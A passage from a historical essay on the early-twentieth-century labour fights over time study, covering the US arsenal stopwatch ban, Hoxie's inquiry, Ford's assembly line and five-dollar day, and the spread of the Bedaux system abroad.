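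The committee's report satisfied neither side. *Scientific Management* (Drury, 1915) describes it as "guarded approval of some and condemnation of other" features of the system. The unions had a large body of testimony and a sympathetic chairman, who became the first US Secretary of Labor in 1913, but the report recommended no new law and the stopwatch was still in use at Watertown after the hearings.

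### What Congress banned

A separate bill to forbid stopwatches and premium pay in government work stalled in 1914. Its supporters, led by Frederick Deitrick, a congressman from Cambridge, next to Watertown, then turned to the two acts that Congress had to pass each year to fund the army and the navy. Members could attach conditions, known as riders, to the money.

U.S. Congress (1915) first put the ban into the naval appropriation act of 3 March 1915. The same rider appeared a day later in *An Act Making appropriations for the support of the Army* (1915). It barred using money from the act to pay any "officer, manager, superintendent, foreman, or other person having charge of the work" of a government employee while that person made, or had someone else make, a time study of the employee's job or movements "with a stop watch or other time-measuring device". It also barred using the money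 to pay any employee a premium, bonus or cash reward beyond regular wages, except for a suggestion that improved the running of a government plant. The army act added that nobody could claim payment for services performed while breaking the rule.

So the rider restricted supervisors through their pay. A foreman who timed a moulder committed no crime, but he could not be paid for the time he spent doing it. Workers lost the chance of a bonus but faced no penalty. The ban covered work funded by those two acts and did not apply to private employers, including those that made guns or ships for the government. It also left most of Taylor's system in place at the arsenals. An officer could keep the planning room, the instruction cards, the better tools and the faster machine speeds, as long as nobody timed the work with a watch or paid a bonus for speed.

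An appropriation act normally lasts one year, so the ban needed renewing. Congress repeated it almost word for word in the naval act of August 1916, but an attempt that year to make it permanent failed. Annual renewal gave the unions a big advantage, because Congress had to keep funding the army and navy. Once the rider was routinely included, its opponents needed a majority to remove it, which they didn't get until 1949.

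One gap in the old rider was that it applied only to people in charge of the work, so it arguably didn't cover visiting consultants. John Fogarty, a Rhode Island congressman who had been a bricklayer and union president, tried to close this gap with a bill titled *To provide that no contract shall be made for time studies*. It would have stopped the navy from hiring an outside person or firm to time its employees. The bill is undated, but it must be from 1947 or later because it went to a House committee that didn't exist before then.

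### Hoxie's inquiry

While the stopwatch campaign continued in Congress, the federal Commission on Industrial Relations was investigating the causes of labour unrest. It heard Taylor and others on efficiency systems in April 1914. Their testimony conflicted so badly that the commission asked Robert Hoxie, an economist at the University of Chicago, to find out what was happening in the factories. Two experts went with him. Robert Valentine, a consultant on employment, represented management, and John Frey, the editor of the moulders' journal, represented labour.

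They visited 35 plants in early 1915 with a questionnaire that takes up more than a hundred pages of the resulting book, *Scientific Management and Labor*. The questions covered the claims of Taylor, Henry Gantt and Harrington Emerson and the unions' objections to them. Hirose's *The "Hoxie Report" and Scientific Management*, a Japanese study of the inquiry, details the findings. Practice varied widely and fell far short of the theory, even in shops the three leaders had organised themselves. Time study and rate-setting depended on the judgement of the people doing them and on what the employer wanted, which undermined Taylor's claim that the resulting task was a scientific fact.

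Taylor's idea of democracy was that workers and managers would be equals because both would obey the same scientific laws. Hoxie called this a noble ideal that might be possible one day, but only with much better psychology, steadier industries and a very different sort of person from the time-study men he had met to announce the laws. Until then, he thought, the practical test of democracy in a shop was how much chance workers had, compared with their employer, to voice demands and get them met. Most of the shops did badly on this test. They treated workers as separate individuals, discouraged them from forming groups, and usually had no grievance procedure and no place for collective bargaining.

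Hoxie's conclusions about skill were gloomier than Nelson's later ones. He believed that even perfect scientific management would keep breaking up skilled trades, and so take away the stable job definitions on which craft unions bargained. But he did not want to suppress scientific management. He compared it to machinery, which had also broken up skilled trades, and asked for education and other social measures to give workers back what they were losing to specialisation.

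Hirose shows that the book, often called the "Hoxie Report", does not give the commission's verdict. Hoxie, Valentine and Frey submitted a report, but the commission's chairman, Frank Walsh, wrote that there had been no time to approve the investigators' reports officially and that they remained personal views. Walsh had dismissed Hoxie partway through the work, for reasons that remain unclear. John Commons, another commissioner, then persuaded Hoxie to publish his material as a book, though Hoxie worried that critics would call it unfinished.

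The commission split over its final report in August 1915. Only Walsh and the three labour members signed the part on scientific management, which the commission's research director, Basil Manly, wrote. Manly summarised Hoxie's findings and made them sound more definite. For example, both texts describe scientific management as autocratic in practice, but Manly left out Hoxie's statement that he would consider later whether it had to be.

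Charles Mixter, an economist who reviewed the book, objected that Hoxie had tested Taylor's principles in shops that weren't applying them. But so few firms had installed the whole system that this objection would make it almost impossible to test. Mixter also complained that both of Hoxie's assistants were "out and out labor men". That complaint has some merit, since Frey belonged to the union that had struck at Watertown and critics doubted that Valentine spoke for management. Dexter Kimball, an engineer, made a better criticism, that Hoxie had relied more on what people told him about the new methods than on direct knowledge of them.

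In any case, the inquiry can't explain the ban, because Congress passed the riders in March 1915, months before either the book or the commission's report came out.

### Renault, Firestone and the arsenals

The carmaker Louis Renault introduced time study at his factory in Billancourt, outside Paris, without most of the reorganisation that was supposed to come first. His workers struck briefly in December 1912 and won elected delegates who could take up disputed rates. This was more than the Watertown moulders had, but the arrangement broke down within weeks. A second strike lasted from February to late March 1913. Renault refused to take back several hundred of the strikers and kept the stopwatch. Taylor thought Renault deserved the trouble because he had ignored expert advice.

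In February 1913, the tyre builders whose rates Firestone had cut after a single day's timing walked out in Akron, Ohio. The strike spread to the other big rubber companies and at its height involved perhaps 15,000 people or more. Most had no union behind them when it began. The Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union open to workers of every trade, sent organisers but had almost no strike fund. By the end of March the strikers had used up their savings, and they went back to work without a settlement. During the strike, a committee of the Ohio Senate came to Akron to investigate. One of its members was William Green, a coal miners' official who later led the AFL. Like the moulders, the rubber workers had a sympathetic former miner asking questions on their behalf, but the investigation led to nothing comparable to the Watertown ban.

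The Watertown strike succeeded even though it was smaller and shorter than the failed strike in Akron. The arsenal's moulders had some structural power, since good moulders took years to train, but they stopped only one department for a week, and the army could easily have waited. Their advantage was that their employer answered to elected politicians. Arsenal workers and their families voted, and they lived close together in a few districts. Their unions belonged to a federation with allies in the House, which the Democrats had controlled since 1911. Congress also paid the wages of the officers who ordered the time studies, so it could stop the practice by refusing to fund it, without appointing inspectors or creating a new offence.

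Rubber workers could vote too, but Ohio's legislature did not pay Firestone's managers. To ban the stopwatch there, it would have had to regulate a private company at a time when American courts often struck down laws that interfered with employment contracts. Firestone and Renault also had competitors. A ban on timing at one tyre company might have raised its costs above its rivals', whereas if an arsenal's gun carriages were expensive, taxpayers paid slightly more and nobody went out of business. The arsenals were therefore an unusually easy place to win a ban. They mostly lacked the competitive pressure that is central to Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

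Luck also helped. The committee's chairman happened to have a union background, and if Deitrick's side had failed to attach the rider in 1915, the War Department would have had two more years to make timing routine before the country entered the First World War. Still, the protection lasted long after anyone at the arsenal was likely to remember Hendry's moulds, continuing for 34 years under governments of both parties.

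### Engineers and unions make peace

Taylor died on 21 March 1915, seventeen days after the army act became law. By then, some of his followers were less sure than he was that science left nothing to bargain over. At the commission's hearings in 1914, most practitioners called unions incompatible with scientific management, but other witnesses said that collective bargaining could and should be combined with it. Drury, writing in early 1915, argued that scientific management removed some of workers' reasons for organising but was not a substitute for collective bargaining.

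Valentine went further that December, when he told Taylor's followers that efficiency required the workers' consent, and that consent meant little unless workers had an organisation through which to give or refuse it. Morris Cooke, who had helped write *Principles*, came to agree. In 1920 he edited a collection of essays on labour and production with Samuel Gompers, the president of the AFL, who had been one of the system's most prominent enemies a few years earlier. In the men's clothing industry, the Amalgamated Clothing Workers had begun to accept measured standards of output, provided the union helped set them.

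One can see this bargain, which reshaped time study without blocking it, as a real gain for workers. The engineers had given up their claim that science alone could fix a fair day's work, which Wilson had pressed Taylor on and Hoxie had found to be false. A clothing worker with a union representative in the room when the standard was set had far more say than Hendry, who had to depend on a friend with a hidden watch.

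The less flattering reading is that management had absorbed the unions, which now argued about how many minutes a job should take and accepted that someone would time it. Harry Braverman took roughly this view of the gentler schools of management that came after Taylor. Cooke and his colleagues wanted higher output, and a union that had agreed to a standard would find it awkward to lead a strike against it.

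The history of the ban gives this second reading some support. In 1920, government workers' unions held on to the rider rather than trade it for a say in time study, and they kept the stopwatch out for another 29 years. Unions in private industry had no such choice, and they probably became willing to bargain over standard times largely because they had been unable to prevent them. A clothing worker in 1920 was still clearly better off with such a bargain than without one. But the Watertown moulders had objected to being timed at all, and on that point the private-sector unions had given way.

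## Ford's assembly line and the five-dollar day, 1913 to 1929

The ban on stopwatches in army and navy workshops would not have stopped an arsenal from building gun carriages on a conveyor. An officer could have tried different speeds and kept the one that gave the best output, without timing anyone or paying a bonus. The Ford Motor Company chose the speed of its first moving line in much the same way in Detroit in 1913. The line made magnetos, which supplied current for the engine's spark. In *My Life and Work* (1922), written with Samuel Crowther, Henry Ford recalled that 60 inches a minute had been too fast and 18 too slow, so the company settled on 44.

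### How a moving line sets the pace

On a moving line, each worker stays at a fixed station and repeats one small part of the job as a conveyor carries the product past. Ford's chassis line had 45 stations. According to a list that Weber reprinted in *Assembly Magazine*, the man at station 42 painted the bolts and nuts on the left side of the car.

The number of cars managers want in a day determines the time at each station. An eight-hour shift has 480 minutes. To build 240 cars, one must leave the line every 480 ÷ 240 = 2 minutes, so each worker has two minutes before the next car arrives. This interval is called the cycle time. For 300 cars, it falls to 480 ÷ 300 = 1.6 minutes, or 96 seconds.

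A manager can speed up the work on an assembly line without speaking to the workers. Suppose the cars are 12 feet apart on a conveyor that moves at 6 feet a minute, the speed of Ford's chassis line. A car reaches each station every two minutes. Running the conveyor at 7.5 feet a minute cuts the interval to 1.6 minutes. Keeping the old speed and placing the cars 9.6 feet apart has the same effect, and a worker may not notice until he starts falling behind.

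Managers choose the number of workers as well as the speed of the line, so a faster line doesn't have to make each man work faster. With one man at each of 45 stations and a two-minute cycle, a car can receive up to 90 minutes of work. If managers cut the cycle to 1.6 minutes, they need 57 stations to fit in the same 90 minutes (90 ÷ 1.6 = 56.25). They can add twelve men and divide the job more finely, so that nobody has to work faster, or keep the original 45 and make each man do his old job in four-fifths of the time.

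A worker on the line who couldn't keep up followed his car into the next man's space, got in his way and held up everyone after him. Taylor's machinist lost only money if he turned nine forgings when the task was ten. *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* (Raff and Summers, 1986) reports that Ford greatly increased the number of supervisors relative to workers between 1913 and 1915. Each lapse now cost the company more, even if it was easier to spot.

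From about 1913 Ford also timed thousands of operations with stopwatches and set a standard output for each, though it paid by the hour or day rather than by the piece. One foreman timed the men who fitted pistons to their rods and found that they spent four hours of a nine-hour day walking. He split the job into three, put a slide along the bench so that nobody had to walk, and cut the squad from 28 men to 14.

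### Results at Highland Park

In 1908 Ford had 450 employees and mostly assembled parts bought from other firms. The parts fitted badly, so skilled mechanics had to file and adjust them. Ford then decided to build only the Model T, with machines that each made one part accurately enough to need no fitting. *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford* (Raff, 1988) cites a survey from about October 1913 in which 2% of the company's jobs were clearly skilled and 72% clearly unskilled. Elsewhere in the car industry, about 83% of workers were still skilled.

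By 1922, according to Ford's own figures, a man could learn 79% of the company's jobs within a week. Even in the foundry, only about 5% of the men were fully skilled moulders or core setters. The rest each did a single operation that took at most two days to learn. Braverman's account of lost skill therefore fits Ford's factory at Highland Park, just outside Detroit, much better than it fits the early factories that Taylor's associates reorganised.

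*My Life and Work* gives these figures for the labour that went into each product:

| Product | Before the line | First moving line | After further changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magneto | about 20 min | 13 min 10 s | 5 min |
| Chassis | 12 h 28 min | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 33 min |
| Engine | 9 h 54 min | not given | 5 h 56 min |

The 93 minutes is the total time that all the men on the line spent on one chassis. People often misread these figures as the time between one finished product and the next. *Ford Methods and the Ford Shops* (2021), an article by a curator at The Henry Ford museum, describes three lines turning out a Model T every 93 minutes. Three lines at that rate would make about 15 cars in an eight-hour day, but Ford made 248,307 cars in a year around then, or more than 800 per working day.

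Ford cut chassis assembly time in two steps. In the first experiment, a rope and windlass dragged the chassis along a 250-foot line while six assemblers walked beside it and picked up parts from piles along the way. This saved 6 hours 38 minutes, about 60% of the eventual reduction, before the men had fixed stations. By 7 October 1913, according to Assembly Magazine, 140 assemblers stood in place along a 150-foot line, but other workers still pushed the chassis by hand. In early 1914 the company raised the line to waist height, divided the work further and soon had a chain pulling the cars. These changes cut the remaining time by nearly three-quarters, to 93 minutes. So a good part of the gain came from having the right parts within reach, but that alone would not have been enough to reach 93 minutes.

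The magneto figures are less reliable. *My Life and Work* gives the old method's time as about 20 minutes per magneto, but it also gives one man's output as 35 to 40 magnetos in a nine-hour day, or only about 14 or 15 minutes each. If the daily output is right, splitting the job among 29 men saved very little labor at first. The later improvement is clearer. At 13 minutes 10 seconds of labor per magneto, 29 men could make about 1,190 in nine hours. After Ford raised the line by eight inches, added a chain and adjusted the speed, 14 men made 1,335 a day.

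As Raff and Summers point out, most of Ford's production workers were not on an assembly line at the end of 1913. They ran machines, but the rate at which the line used parts increasingly set their pace too.

### Quitting

Ford's workers had no union agreement, but they could leave. Labour turnover, as Owen explains in *History of Labor Turnover in the U.S.*, is usually the number of people who quit, lose their jobs or are laid off for every 100 employees. In 1913, 50,448 people left Ford, which had an average workforce of 13,623. Its turnover was therefore 370%, in a city where 200% was common. Nearly four in five of those who left had resigned, and most gave no notice. Of the roughly 7,300 who left in March, 71% were "five-day men", who had stopped coming to work and whom the company removed from its rolls after five days.

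Absence was high as well. On 6 October 1913, 1,250 of 12,548 workers were absent, so the foremen had to fill about a tenth of the posts with men who didn't know the task. The economist John Commons wrote that workers who behaved like this were "conducting a continuous unorganized strike". It had a big advantage over the rubber workers' strike in Akron that spring, because a man who found another job didn't need a strike fund. But it had no leaders who could bargain with Ford over terms for ending it.

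In the summer of 1913 Ford asked John Lee, its first personnel manager, to find out what was wrong. Lee blamed long and exhausting days, low wages, bad housing, poor conditions in the shops and, perhaps above all, foremen who handled their men badly. On 1 October the company raised wages by 15%, replaced its many inconsistent pay rates with a simple scale, and took away the foremen's power to fire workers.

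This may have reduced turnover more than the pay rise that followed. About 7,300 workers left in March 1913, 785 in October and 447 in March 1914, so most of the fall came before the five-dollar day. But turnover seems to have jumped again in November and December. A slump in the Detroit region also made workers more reluctant to leave. Raff estimates that the slump could account for up to half of the fall in turnover between 1913 and 1914.

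### The five-dollar day

On 5 January 1914 Ford announced that it would shorten the working day from nine hours to eight and raise the minimum daily pay of workers who qualified from about $2.34 to $5. The company described part of the $5 as wages and the rest as a share of profits. The lowest-paid man got 34 cents an hour in wages and 28½ cents in profits, or $5 a day. A man whose wage was 54 cents an hour got another 21 cents in profits and made $6 a day.

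The company could withdraw a worker's share of the profits because of how he lived, which would leave the lowest-paid man with $2.72 a day. The plan covered married men who lived with their families and took good care of them, single men over 22 with thrifty habits, and women and younger men who were the sole support of a relative. It left out most other women until October 1916, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. The company soon required six months' service as well.

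A new Sociological Department sent investigators to workers' homes with interpreters and drivers. Ford wrote that there were about fifty investigators, but Raff and Summers put the number at 150. The investigators checked whether a man drank too much, gambled, kept his house clean and put money in a savings account, and they tried to stop immigrant families from taking in lodgers. A man who failed could recover all the withheld money if he reformed within thirty days, or part of it if he took longer. The company gave any money he did not recover to charity. The company also compiled *The Quality of Habits of Ford Motor Company Employees, According to Nationality* (1917).

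By the company's figures, 60% of the men qualified for the five-dollar day at once and 87% had qualified after a year. Ford later conceded that the investigators had sometimes been petty, and wrote that prying into employees' private lives was out of date.

A week after the announcement, 12,000 men gathered outside the factory in near-zero weather, and the police turned a fire hose on them. Bundy, in *Work of the Employment Department of the Ford Motor Co* (1916), told a conference of employment managers that the company was still receiving two to three thousand written applications a day. Turnover fell to 54% in 1914 and 16% in 1915. On 6 October 1914, 2.5% of the workforce was absent, down from a tenth in the count a year earlier.

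### Why Ford paid

Henry Ford expected the plan to cost $10 million in 1914, about half of that year's forecast profits. He called it an act of social justice, not charity, but also one of the best cost-cutting moves the company ever made. Economists have since argued over whether it was an efficiency wage, pay above the market rate that earns back its cost by making workers more productive.

Lower turnover could have covered only a small part of the cost of the pay rise. Raff and Summers assumed that training a new worker cost $30, which they thought generous because the jobs were so simple. After allowing for the slump, they estimated that the plan reduced turnover by 0.52 percentage points per working day. That saved 0.0052 × $30, or about 16 cents per worker per day, against a pay rise of $2.66. The saving was 6% of the cost, or 19% on the most favourable figures. The calculation leaves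 out the disruption caused by not knowing who would turn up, which must have cost a lot on a line where every post had to be filled. Still, this disruption would have had to cost several times as much as training to justify doubling everyone's pay.

A better explanation is that Ford paid more to get more effort. A man who earns twice what he could get elsewhere has a strong reason to do as he is told. William Klann, a production foreman, remembered the management saying that it wanted twice the work for twice the wages. "We just simply turned up the speed of the lines," he said. In 1914 Ford made 15% more cars a day with 14% fewer workers, so output per worker rose by about a third per day and, because the day was shorter, by about half per hour. Some of this gain came from the assembly line itself, which was spreading through the factory in the same months, and nobody can cleanly separate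 its effect from that of the higher pay. The explanation also has a weakness, because employers should need to pay for effort mainly where they can't easily see it, and on a conveyor they usually can.

Raff later rejected the efficiency-wage explanation that he and Summers had favoured. He argued that Ford was sharing its rents, the exceptionally high profits it made from the Model T, because it feared collective action. Its profits in 1912–13 were about 31% of sales, and it had filled the factory with machines that were no use for anything else. A few groups of men acting together could have left those machines idle. The threat was real, since the Industrial Workers of the World, which had sent organisers to Akron, held meetings outside Highland Park in 1913 and led a short strike at the Studebaker car company in Detroit that June. Raff also notes that Ford invited only the three Detroit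 newspapers to the announcement, which suggests that the company was mainly addressing its own workers.

The historian Stephen Meyer puts more weight on the plan's conditions. *The Five Dollar Day* (Meyer 1981) treats the plan as an attempt to change how immigrant workers thought and behaved, starting with their homes. That explains why Ford used investigators, which a plain pay rise would not have needed.

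Ford probably had several of these motives. Raff's account of why the sum was so large seems the most persuasive, although the evidence that Ford feared a union is mostly circumstantial. Meyer explains the conditions attached to the money. On either account, Ford paid because he still depended on thousands of people to turn up, keep pace and not join together to stop the line.

### What the workers did not get

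By quitting, and through the threat of more organised resistance, workers had won a shorter day and much higher pay. They still had no say over the speed of the line and no representative to challenge it, and Ford did not recognise a union until 1941. Moving dismissals from the foremen to an employment office protected men from a bad-tempered foreman, but management still made the decision. The company had also gained some authority over workers' homes.

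The pay rise also made quitting, which had prompted it, a weaker check on Ford. In 1913 a man who disliked his job could leave and earn about the same elsewhere. A year later he stood to lose half his income, and thousands of applicants were waiting for his place. Some men still left. At the conference that Bundy addressed, a speaker named Winslow described former shop assistants who reached the $5 rate, or $30 for a six-day week, but found that they couldn't "stand the gaff" and went back to selling ribbon for $12 or $15 a week.

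Prices rose sharply during and after the war, and the raise lost much of its value. By 1922 Ford's minimum was $6 a day, but on the price index that Raff and Summers use, $6 in 1921 bought about what $3.38 had bought in 1914. That was still well above the old $2.34, but about a third less than the original five dollars. Turnover had also risen again. Ford wrote in 1922 that he no longer kept exact figures, but he guessed 3% to 6% a month, or 36% to 72% a year. The work was still hard, and Meyer quotes a Yale student who spent a summer at Ford some years after the plan began as saying, "You've got to work like hell in Ford's."

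### The spread of the line

Ford made his methods easy to copy. He let two journalists, Horace Arnold and Fay Faurote, into Highland Park, and their 1915 book printed photographs, floor plans and times for each operation. The A. W. Shaw Company's management handbook *Labor* (1915) used a picture of the chassis line as an example to other employers and gave the time saved in the caption. Competition gave them a stronger reason to copy Ford. The price of the Model T fell from $600 in 1913 to an eventual low of $260, and Ford built 1.8 million of the cars in 1923. A rival that still assembled each car in one place had little hope of matching that price.

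The other large American carmakers had moving lines by the early 1920s, and makers of vacuum cleaners and radios adopted conveyors during the decade. In Europe, Citroën started a line in Paris in 1919, Fiat opened its Lingotto works in Turin in 1923, and Opel followed in Germany in 1924. Morris, the biggest British carmaker, kept pushing its cars by hand until the 1930s and relied on piece rates to keep its men working fast. A firm could evidently make cars in large numbers for some time without using a conveyor to set the pace.

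Good counts of these lines are scarce, but wages give some idea of what came with them. In January 1914 other Detroit carmakers said they would keep paying the usual rate, and Raff found no general rise in the city's wages until war orders arrived, which he considered a separate matter. But by 1928, before unions had much influence in the car industry, its wages were almost 40% higher than those in the rest of manufacturing. Raff and Summers cite the historian John Rae's view that firms adopted Ford's high wages along with his technology. If so, Ford lost much of his wage lead because other carmakers raised their pay too, while car workers in general still earned more than other factory workers.

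The spread of the assembly line also left workers with fewer other places to work. Charles Madison, a skilled mechanic, left Dodge for Ford around the time of the five-dollar day. At Ford he was too tired in the evenings to read or go to a concert, so he returned to Dodge, where the foreman wasn't surprised to see him. By the late 1920s, a car worker who wanted to escape the line would probably have had to leave the industry and take a large pay cut.

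## How time study spread through war, governments and consultants, 1914 to 1948

Time study needed little more than a watch and a clerk, while a moving assembly line paid off only for a firm that sold one product in large numbers and could arrange its factory around that product. Between 1914 and 1948, time study reached navy yards, hosiery mills, biscuit factories and tobacco warehouses across the industrial world. Workers struck against it in many of these places and often won better terms, but employers elsewhere kept adopting it.

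### Journals, translations and lecture halls

Engineers abroad first knew Taylor for developing a high-speed steel that improved cutting tools and attracted a lot of attention at the Paris Exposition of 1900. His ideas about management then spread through the same technical journals that had covered the steel. According to Nelson, the German engineers' association's journal published a long report in 1901, and a German translation of *Shop Management* appeared in 1904. In France, Henri Le Chatelier, a distinguished chemist, published *Shop Management* in his metallurgical review around 1907. Yoichi Ueno, a university teacher and consultant, translated *Principles* into Japanese in 1913. A Swedish edition came out the same year with a preface by Erik August Forsberg, an engineer at Separator, which made milk separators. According to *Taylorism, Worker Resistance, and Industrial Relations in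 Sweden* (Mirsafian, 2023), Forsberg was using time studies to set piece rates there by 1907.

Few foreign engineers spent long with Taylor in Philadelphia, and Frank Gilbreth was the only member of Taylor's circle who spent much time working in Europe before the war. Most people abroad therefore learned the system from print, which probably made it easier to adopt the stopwatch and ignore the rest. Union leaders in Britain, France and Germany also read about the system and followed the Watertown dispute closely. The Renault strikes of 1912 and 1913 made them more wary.

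In the United States, universities took over much of the teaching. Pennsylvania State College opened the first industrial engineering department in 1909, and its third-year students took a course called "Shop Time Study". Nelson checked the course descriptions of 21 large or prestigious universities and found scientific management in nearly all of them by 1920. The number of students majoring in business rose from 9,000 in 1915 to 58,000 in 1926. Nelson thinks that by 1930 professors rivalled consultants as promoters of the system. Unions that could strike against a particular time-study man had no similar power over the courses that trained his successors.

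### War production in France

From the autumn of 1914, European employers had to produce far more without a matching increase in materials or labour. They brought in women, disabled workers and others who were new to the jobs. France is the best-documented case. At the Penhoët navy yard in Saint-Nazaire, the military gave Léon Guillet, a close friend of Le Chatelier, a free hand to set up a planning department, time studies and a bonus wage. Nelson knows of no French strike against scientific management during the war.

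Albert Thomas, a socialist who ran munitions production from May 1915 to September 1917, was the system's most powerful French supporter. Cross's *Redefining Workers' Control* describes how he promoted piece rates, motion study and the division of labour. Taylor had timed first-class men, but Thomas wanted piece rates based on average ability and the average output of the machine. He also wanted shop stewards, compulsory arbitration and a promise from the unions not to strike.

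The metalworkers' union came to accept much of this. Its leader, Alphonse Merrheim, had said before the war that Taylorism turned the worker into an automaton, but also that industry needed a rational organisation of work and that workers should supervise it. In July 1918 his federation accepted the new methods, expecting in return a shorter day, better pay and a say in how employers made the changes.

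It got the shorter day when parliament, with huge May Day strikes approaching, passed an eight-hour law on 23 April 1919. The metalworkers' own settlement that month raised hourly wages to make up for the lost hours but gave piece workers nothing, on the theory that they would produce more. Metalworkers in Paris struck against the settlement that summer without their federation's support, and lost. In January 1921 the metal and mining employers broke off talks about shop stewards. By then the government no longer needed shells, and the unions were losing members and about to split over communism. The eight-hour law survived the employers' attacks on it in the 1920s, but the unions got no lasting say over new methods.

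Historians disagree about how much timing went on in the war factories. Aimée Moutet, whose work Nelson draws on, found that scientific management made substantial inroads. Cross calls its use quite limited, mainly because small workshops did much of the work. He cites a government survey from 1921 to 1927 of how factories had coped with the eight-hour day. Of the 66 that replied, 28 had brought in new or additional machines, 27 had introduced piece work, and one had adopted time and motion study. The survey doesn't settle the disagreement, because a factory that had timed its workers since 1916 might not have listed this as a response to the new law. But it does suggest that French managers who needed more output from a shorter day seldom turned to time study. The war seems to have done more to win over ministers and union leaders than to change how factory work was done.

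### Rationalisation in Germany and Japan

In Germany after the war, people spoke of "rationalisation", a word that covered factory methods, economic planning and cartels. A semi-official efficiency board, the Reichskuratorium für Wirtschaftlichkeit, promoted it alongside big engineering firms such as Siemens and AEG. The Japanese government set up committees on rationalisation where engineers could make their case. Detailed knowledge often came through business partners. Takeo Kato of Mitsubishi Electric visited Westinghouse in 1925 and brought home its factory manual and time-study guide.

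National boards of this kind turned efficiency into a public cause, and many union leaders supported it. Nelson attributes their new tolerance to more careful timing, the labour reforms that came with it, the attraction of American living standards, and the unions' own decline. Their members didn't always agree. Mirsafian notes that one slogan of the German unions in the 1920s was that piecework is murder.

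### The Soviet Union

The Soviet government backed scientific management more openly than any other. Lenin began writing favourably about Taylor in 1914. His main ally in this was Alexei Gastev, a revolutionary who had trained as a teacher, become a metalworker and worked in several large Paris factories while in exile. Gastev was working at the Aivaz plant in St Petersburg in 1913 when its workers struck over a clumsy attempt at time study. He remained an enthusiast and saw the system as a way of "making every man a manager".

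In 1920 Gastev won official support for an Institute of Labour in Moscow. Twenty groups were doing research under it by early 1921, and 58 by mid-1923. Most worked on industrial output, but others studied how to sort mail, harvest potatoes and cure syphilis. Rivals accused Gastev of caring too much about time study and too little about people, and his announcement that "the time has come to thoroughly process man" supported their charge.

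Gastev made little headway in the factories. In 1927 he complained that the director, the chief engineer and most foremen opposed the management expert, who also clashed with the workers. Walter Polakov, a left-wing American consultant who spent a year and a half in the Soviet Union around 1930, reported that time and motion study was little known there. Nelson thinks Polakov probably missed some quieter changes. By then Gastev had lost his chief patron, Felix Dzerzhinsky, who died in 1926, and Stalin's rise was ending official support. The authorities purged some of Gastev's followers as early as 1929 and arrested him in 1938. In the mid-1930s the regime celebrated Stakhanovites, workers who broke output records. Nelson interprets their movement as a rebellion against time study and the managers who relied on it.

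Shop-floor opposition is hard to separate from the political infighting that brought Gastev down. But the state backed him for most of the 1920s, and the directors and foremen who would have had to run his system still didn't want it. An outsider timing the work didn't help directors meet their targets or foremen keep the peace in their shops.

### How the Bedaux system worked

In the West, consultants did more than anyone to put time study into ordinary factories. Harrington Emerson, who had been a consultant at the Santa Fe railroad's repair shops, had over two hundred clients between 1907 and 1925. By the mid-1920s several large firms, including General Motors and Westinghouse, had adopted his system, and former Emerson employees often ran the departments that maintained it. Nelson finds that Emerson's men spent most of their time on time studies and incentive pay because that was what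 clients wanted. Consultants competed harder for work after the recession of 1920–21 made executives watch their costs.

Charles Bedaux outdid the other consultants. He left France for the United States in 1906, washed dishes and dug tunnels under the Hudson, and became a clerk at a chemical company in St Louis. When the company hired an efficiency expert, Bedaux studied the man's work, told the managers it had achieved very little, and took over the job. He later built up a consulting firm by promising clients that he would save them more than he charged. He gave no speeches and published no articles about his methods.

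Steven Kreis, in his chapter of Nelson's *A Mental Revolution*, used the British company's records to reconstruct what its clients bought. Bedaux claimed to measure all human labour in one unit, the B. One B was a minute divided between work and rest, in proportions that depended on how tiring the job was. If lifting a crate takes 36 seconds at a normal pace and the engineer allows 24 seconds' rest, the lift counts as one B. So does a light packing job that takes 54 seconds and needs six seconds' rest. This let managers compare a packer with a solderer, and they posted every worker's score the next day. A normal worker produced 60 Bs an hour, and the engineers aimed for 80.

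Workers got their base rate however little they produced. Each B above 60 an hour added a bonus of a sixtieth of the hourly rate. The worker received 75% of this bonus, and the other 25% went to supervisors and to workers who supplied or serviced the job. For example, if a woman on a base rate of 12 pence an hour produced 80 Bs in an hour, her 20 extra Bs would be worth 20 ÷ 60 × 12 = 4 pence. She would get 3 pence of that, so she would earn 15 pence, or 25% above her base rate, for output 33% above the norm.

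Employers gained much more from workers who started below the norm, because no bonus was due until they passed it. Kreis prints a weekly sheet from British-American Tobacco, dated March 1929, for twelve jobs such as packing, soldering and trucking cases. These jobs averaged 23.2 Bs an hour before Bedaux's engineers arrived and 39.8 in the week on the sheet, a rise of 72%. None of the twelve reached the norm of 60 on average that week, so if the firm applied the standard rule, most of these workers would have earned little or no bonus.

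The same arithmetic explains a common complaint, that output rose much more than pay. A man who goes from 40 Bs an hour to 70 produces 75% more. He passes the norm of 60 by 10 Bs, so his pay rises by 10 ÷ 60 × 75%, or 12.5%. Kilner (1937), in *"Bedaux" and the Workers*, an attack on the system in a socialist paper, put the usual rise in output per worker at 50% to 75%, based on the company's own claims, and the rise in earnings at 10% to 20%. Kilner opposed the system, but these figures are about what Bedaux's pay rule should produce.

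The system depended on how the engineer rated the job, and Bedaux had no better way to do this than Taylor. He claimed to have an elaborate chart of effort and rest values. Kreis asked former Bedaux engineers, consultants and historians in Britain and the United States about it, and none could remember such a chart. Kreis suspects it may have been "a clever bit of salesmanship".

The company's own figures show how fast it grew:

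| Year | Engineers | Plants using or installing the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1918 | 2 | 3 |
| 1925 | 19 | 85 |
| 1928 | 94 | 233 |
| 1931 | 205 | 632 |

The engineers had not yet finished at 123 of the 632 plants. By 1937, according to another estimate Kreis cites, the clients included 500 American firms, 225 British, 144 French, 49 Italian and 39 Dutch.

The British totals don't agree. Kreis's yearly list of new client firms adds up to 477 between 1926 and 1948. His breakdown by industry adds up to 566 by 1949, and elsewhere he gives a total of 606 applications. Counting a firm again when the engineers returned to it might explain the highest figure, but not why the yearly list has 230 firms for 1926 to 1939 and the industry breakdown only 178. We can safely say only that several hundred British firms used the system, often in just part of a factory.

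Bedaux's method suited employers who wanted quick results. Taylor had wanted three or four years for a reorganisation, but in Britain Bedaux's engineers finished nearly half their assignments within twelve months, usually without asking for much new machinery. Smith and Boyns (2005) argue in *Scientific management and the pursuit of control in Britain to c.1960* that British managers had in any case largely ignored Taylor's ideas about industrial harmony and concentrated on control through piecework.

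The savings didn't always appear. At Cooper's, a Glasgow biscuit maker, the engineers stayed ten months and charged over £3,000. On their advice the firm spent £12,000 on machinery, and its wage bill rose by £5,000 a year. A government conciliation officer reported that the firm was left losing about £2,000 a year.

### Strikes, sabotage and the unions' inquiry

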